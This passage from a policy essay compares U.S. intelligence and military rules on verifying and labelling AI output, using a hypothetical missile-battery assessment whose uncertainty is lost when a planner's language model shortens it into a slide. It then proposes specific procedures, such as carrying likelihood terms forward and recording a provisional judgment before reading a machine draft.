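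In December 2024, the U.S. Marine Corps issued *United States Marine Corps Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which gives the same instruction to distrust and verify all outputs, Breaking Defense reported. The guidance lets users decide whether to add a citation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Marine Corps Issues Generative AI Guidance*. A 2026 Marine Corps message, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, made GenAI.mil the service's standard platform. *Practical SI Use for Marines*, Semper Admin's guide to the service's rules, says that all personnel must evaluate and verify the platform's output before using it for official purposes, and that the user is accountable for the resulting product.

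Only a few military instructions address the user's own thinking. Marine Corps University lets people use AI to improve their written work but prohibits using it to replace their own "foundational analysis, critical thought, or expression." A teacher can test whether students did their own thinking by asking them to defend an argument without notes. The policy applies to staff, faculty and students, so it does not bind an intelligence section in the field.

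### What the comparison shows

The table applies the six questions to the main clauses. "Open" means that the rule does not settle the point.

| Rule | Who acts | What they do | When | How much is enough | Record | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203, likelihood | Agency head, through the product | Use official terms | Whenever a product states likelihood | Seven numerical bands | The product | Poor rating |
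| ICS 206-01, AI citation | Analyst | Describe the AI | When citing it | Listed details, but no minimum accuracy | Endnote | Poor rating |
| ICD 505, responsibility | All IC personnel | Remain responsible | Whenever they use AI insights | Open | Open | Agency process to identify who is accountable |
| ICD 505, notification | Open | Inform recipients | On receipt | "Substantially influenced" | Notice, such as a watermark | Open |
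| 2020 framework, accountable human | Agency | Decide who answers for the AI | Open | Depends on risk, without a scale | Agency's documentation | Open |
| Defense Department AI principle | All personnel | Use judgment and care | Throughout the AI's life | "Appropriate" | Open | Open |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Three senior officials | Verify seven conditions | Before development and before fielding | "Appropriate" judgment, "sufficient" testing | Request to the policy office | Weapon does not go ahead |
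| Army, checking | User | Verify outputs | Before use | All outputs | Open | Open |
| Army, labelling | User | Label the document | Open | Any AI-generated part | The document | Open |
| Marine Corps, 2026 message | User | Evaluate and verify outputs | Before official use | Any output | Open | User is accountable |

The rule on wording has exact numbers, unlike the rule on lethal weapons, because probability has a natural scale and human judgment lacks one. The weapons directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so other documents may contain numbers. Even then, a test that found a drone identifies trucks correctly 99% of the time would not show how much judgment its operator exercised.

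Only the weapons review has an automatic consequence, and it applies to the weapon rather than to a person. Service members can face a court-martial for disobeying an order, but an instruction that they "should" verify an AI's output would be a weak basis for a charge. Like the analytic standards, the service instructions rely mainly on supervisors noticing poor work.

The Army's labelling rule is clearer than ICD 505's notification clause because it names the user and covers any AI-generated part of a document. It is too broad, since a paper needs a label even if generative AI contributed only a heading. It is also too narrow, because it applies only to tools that generate content. An analyst who relied on a classifier to identify a missile launcher would not have to mention it, whereas ICD 505 would require a notice if the classifier substantially influenced the product. An analyst who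 followed both rules would give readers a better account of AI's role than one who followed either alone.

"Verify all outputs" is also less concrete than it looks. If it takes three minutes to check a report against a machine's summary, checking a summary of 400 reports takes 20 hours. Most users won't do that, and the Army does not specify which shortcuts are acceptable, so in effect each user decides how much checking is enough. Lawrence, a DefenseScoop reporter, quotes an Army doctrine official who promised that people would review "every line" a model produced for doctrine writers. Such review is feasible for a manual that takes months to write but not for a briefing due in an hour.

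The intelligence rules are mostly concrete about the written product and vague about the analyst's reasoning, while the military rules are mostly concrete about approving weapons and vague about staff judgment. However, the weapons directive specifies who reviews a system and when, but not how good the test results must be. The military services also give fairly concrete guidance on how staff should handle AI output, though like the intelligence rules, they leave open how staff should reach a judgment.

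ICD 203 goes further on reasoning than most of the military texts do. Its objectivity standard binds analysts themselves, but it does not specify how much contrary information they must consider or require them to record what they considered, so a supervisor can't easily tell whether they complied.

### Why the two sets of rules differ

Detailed requirements make sense for an analytic product because it still exists after its readers have used it. Reviewers can reopen it a year later, compare it with its sources and have three people score it. Anyone with the right clearance can see whether the analyst met the requirements.

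A decision under fire leaves much less to examine. The ship's log may show that an officer switched the gun to automatic at 14:02:10, but not what the officer thought the radar track was or what would have happened if they had waited. The officer may not remember accurately. Reviewing the decision afterwards also can't protect anyone the gun has already hit by mistake. The department therefore does most of its checking in advance, by testing the weapon, reviewing its design and training the operator.

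Weapons are also easier to test in advance than intelligence assessments. Engineers can fire at a thousand simulated missiles and count the failures, but nobody can test a forecast of a coup that way.

This explains the rules for combat but not the lack of rules on staff judgment. A planning staff may spend weeks on an operation and produce dozens of papers. The department could reread those papers and grade how they treat uncertainty, as ODNI does with intelligence products. A more likely explanation is that the department wrote its detailed rules for weapons, where a malfunction could obviously kill people, before language models began to summarise the intelligence behind a commander's decision.

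Congress has started to address the other models. According to LawAI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing AI models that the Defense Department already uses. The framework could provide accuracy tests for staff tools, but a tested tool can still omit a caveat, so a person still has to check for omissions.

### From an analyst to a commander's staff

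Several IC organisations belong to the Defense Department, so their staff fall under both IC and department rules. NGA, the imagery agency, for example, designed its AI training to follow the department's ethical guidance. The training is for people who write AI models and people who use them, and everyone who takes the certification must sign a pledge to act responsibly (NGA, 2024). Both sets of rules apply to an assessment while it stays inside such an agency, but there are gaps in coverage once it leaves.

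Suppose an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves both the Pentagon and the IC, assesses a coastal missile battery that could threaten a landing. A language model summarises 30 reports for the analyst, and a classifier identifies launchers in recent images. The analyst reads the main reports, but no imagery analyst is free to check the pictures. The finished product reads:

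> The battery is likely operational (about 60%). We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests mainly on an AI classifier's detections, which no imagery analyst has checked.

This meets ICD 203's requirements on uncertainty and shows readers what part AI played in the judgment. The analyst must also cite the reports and images properly and remains responsible under ICD 505. As a Defense Department employee, the analyst must also exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

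The product then goes to the staff of the commander who will lead the landing. A planner with 40 other documents to read gives it to a language model approved for secret material and asks for one slide. The slide reads "Coastal battery operational" and leaves out the likelihood, the low confidence and the mention of the classifier.

The duty to express uncertainty no longer applies when a planner outside the IC makes a slide, because ICD 203 covers only the IC's analytic products. Intelligence officers on the same staff may belong to DIA and so have to follow the directive in their own products, but it does not require them to review every planner's slides.

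ICD 505's notification duty also ends with the planner. The analyst informed the planner, who received the data, but the directive does not oblige a planner outside the IC to inform the commander. If the staff follows the Army's guidance, the planner should label the slide as AI-generated, but that label refers to the language model that shortened the text, not to the classifier that found the launchers. The commander might ask whether anyone checked the slide, hear truthfully that the planner compared it with DIA's paper, and never learn that nobody checked the images.

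Suppose the commander then orders a strike. If an operator selects the battery as the target and the missile is designed to hit only that target, the missile is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review under Directive 3000.09. A person has exercised judgment over the use of force, as the directive requires. The law of war and the rules of engagement still apply, and the commander remains responsible for the order. But the commander does not know there is about a 40% chance that the battery is not operational, or that the vehicles in the images might not be launchers.

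A modest rule would close most of this gap by requiring any staff product that repeats an intelligence judgment to copy the judgment's likelihood term, confidence statement and any notice about AI word for word. That would add about 30 words to the slide. ICD 505 already directs the IC's chief AI officer to make the community's AI work with the Defense Department's and to set up procedures for sharing information about risks in contractors' systems. That official could propose the rule to the Pentagon. The White House memorandum also ordered the two sides to develop a common AI curriculum and to start exchanging data and models within 120 days. The curriculum could teach the rule, and the exchanges will make handovers like this more common.

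Sometimes no analyst is involved. NGA has said that troops can use its computer vision directly through Maven, the Pentagon's system for analysing battlefield data. A detection on a screen may not count as an analytic product, in which case ICD 203's likelihood terms would not apply to it. The main safeguards would then be NGA's accreditation of the model, the user's training and ICD 505's requirement to tell recipients that the data came from AI.

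CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that links detection, decision and attack as a weapon system in its own right, and updating the Pentagon's definitions to match. If the new definition covered the planner's summarising tool, the staff could not use the tool until someone had tested whether it dropped words such as "likely". However, a definition that broad could require the same few senior officials to review hundreds of office tools. They would have to delegate most of the reviews, making the procedure much less strict. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends tightening the existing terms instead, because people already confuse different kinds of autonomous system.

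### Whether the rules should be more specific

There are good arguments for leaving standards general. The ship's gun and the drone show that one threshold can't suit every task. Detailed rules also go out of date quickly. The Marine Corps' 2026 message replaced one from October 2024 and, according to Semper Admin's *MARADMIN 018/26*, told Marines to stop using a chatbot called NIPRGPT. Rules for using NIPRGPT would have lasted little more than a year, but it still makes sense to require Marines to verify a machine's output.

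Detailed rules can also give people an excuse. If a rule requires analysts to check ten reports, an analyst who suspects that the eleventh is wrong can skip it and still comply. Under a general duty of care, a supervisor can always ask whether ten was enough.

However, a general duty is hard to teach and even harder to enforce fairly. A new analyst can't practise "appropriate" judgment without knowing what it looks like, and two supervisors may expect different things. After a failure, investigators can decide that almost any amount of checking was inappropriate. Junior staff, who have the least say over deadlines and tools, are the most exposed to this.

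A standard can stay general and still have specific procedures beneath it. A comparison of allied policies on AI in targeting, published by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, takes this approach. It allows for different broad formulas in different countries and offers five draft procedures for individual units. When its equipment changes, a unit can rewrite a procedure without reopening national policy.

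ICD 203 combines a general aim with a specific rule. Products should explain uncertainty, and they must use particular terms for likelihood. The likelihood bands have outlasted several generations of AI because they govern what the reader sees, whatever tool the analyst used. A rule about a particular model's settings would not have lasted as long.

Rules about skills can be specific too. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a bill published by Senator Mark Kelly, would require regular assessments of whether operators can identify targets and assess threats manually. It would also let them report concerns about a system's reliability or controls without fear of reprisal. The bill would require these tests mainly because AI may be unavailable or unreliable in combat, but they would also show whether operators had kept the skill they need to reject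 a machine's mistake. Intelligence agencies could test analysts in a similar way by having them occasionally write an assessment without AI.

For judgment in everyday work, the best candidate is still the rule that analysts record a provisional view before they open a machine's draft. It answers all six questions. The analyst chooses one of ICD 203's likelihood terms and writes two sentences of reasons in a file that the system time-stamps. If the note is missing, the supervisor returns the paper. In the missile battery case, the note might read "Roughly even chance. Two reports describe deliveries of fuel. Both are a month old." If the analyst later wrote "likely", the supervisor could ask what in the machine's draft had justified the change.

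Following the rule would take perhaps five minutes per product. It would not suit machine-generated alerts or cases where the analyst cannot read the evidence without a model's help. Some analysts would write a careless note just to get to the draft, but a supervisor could see these notes and talk to an analyst who writes one every week.
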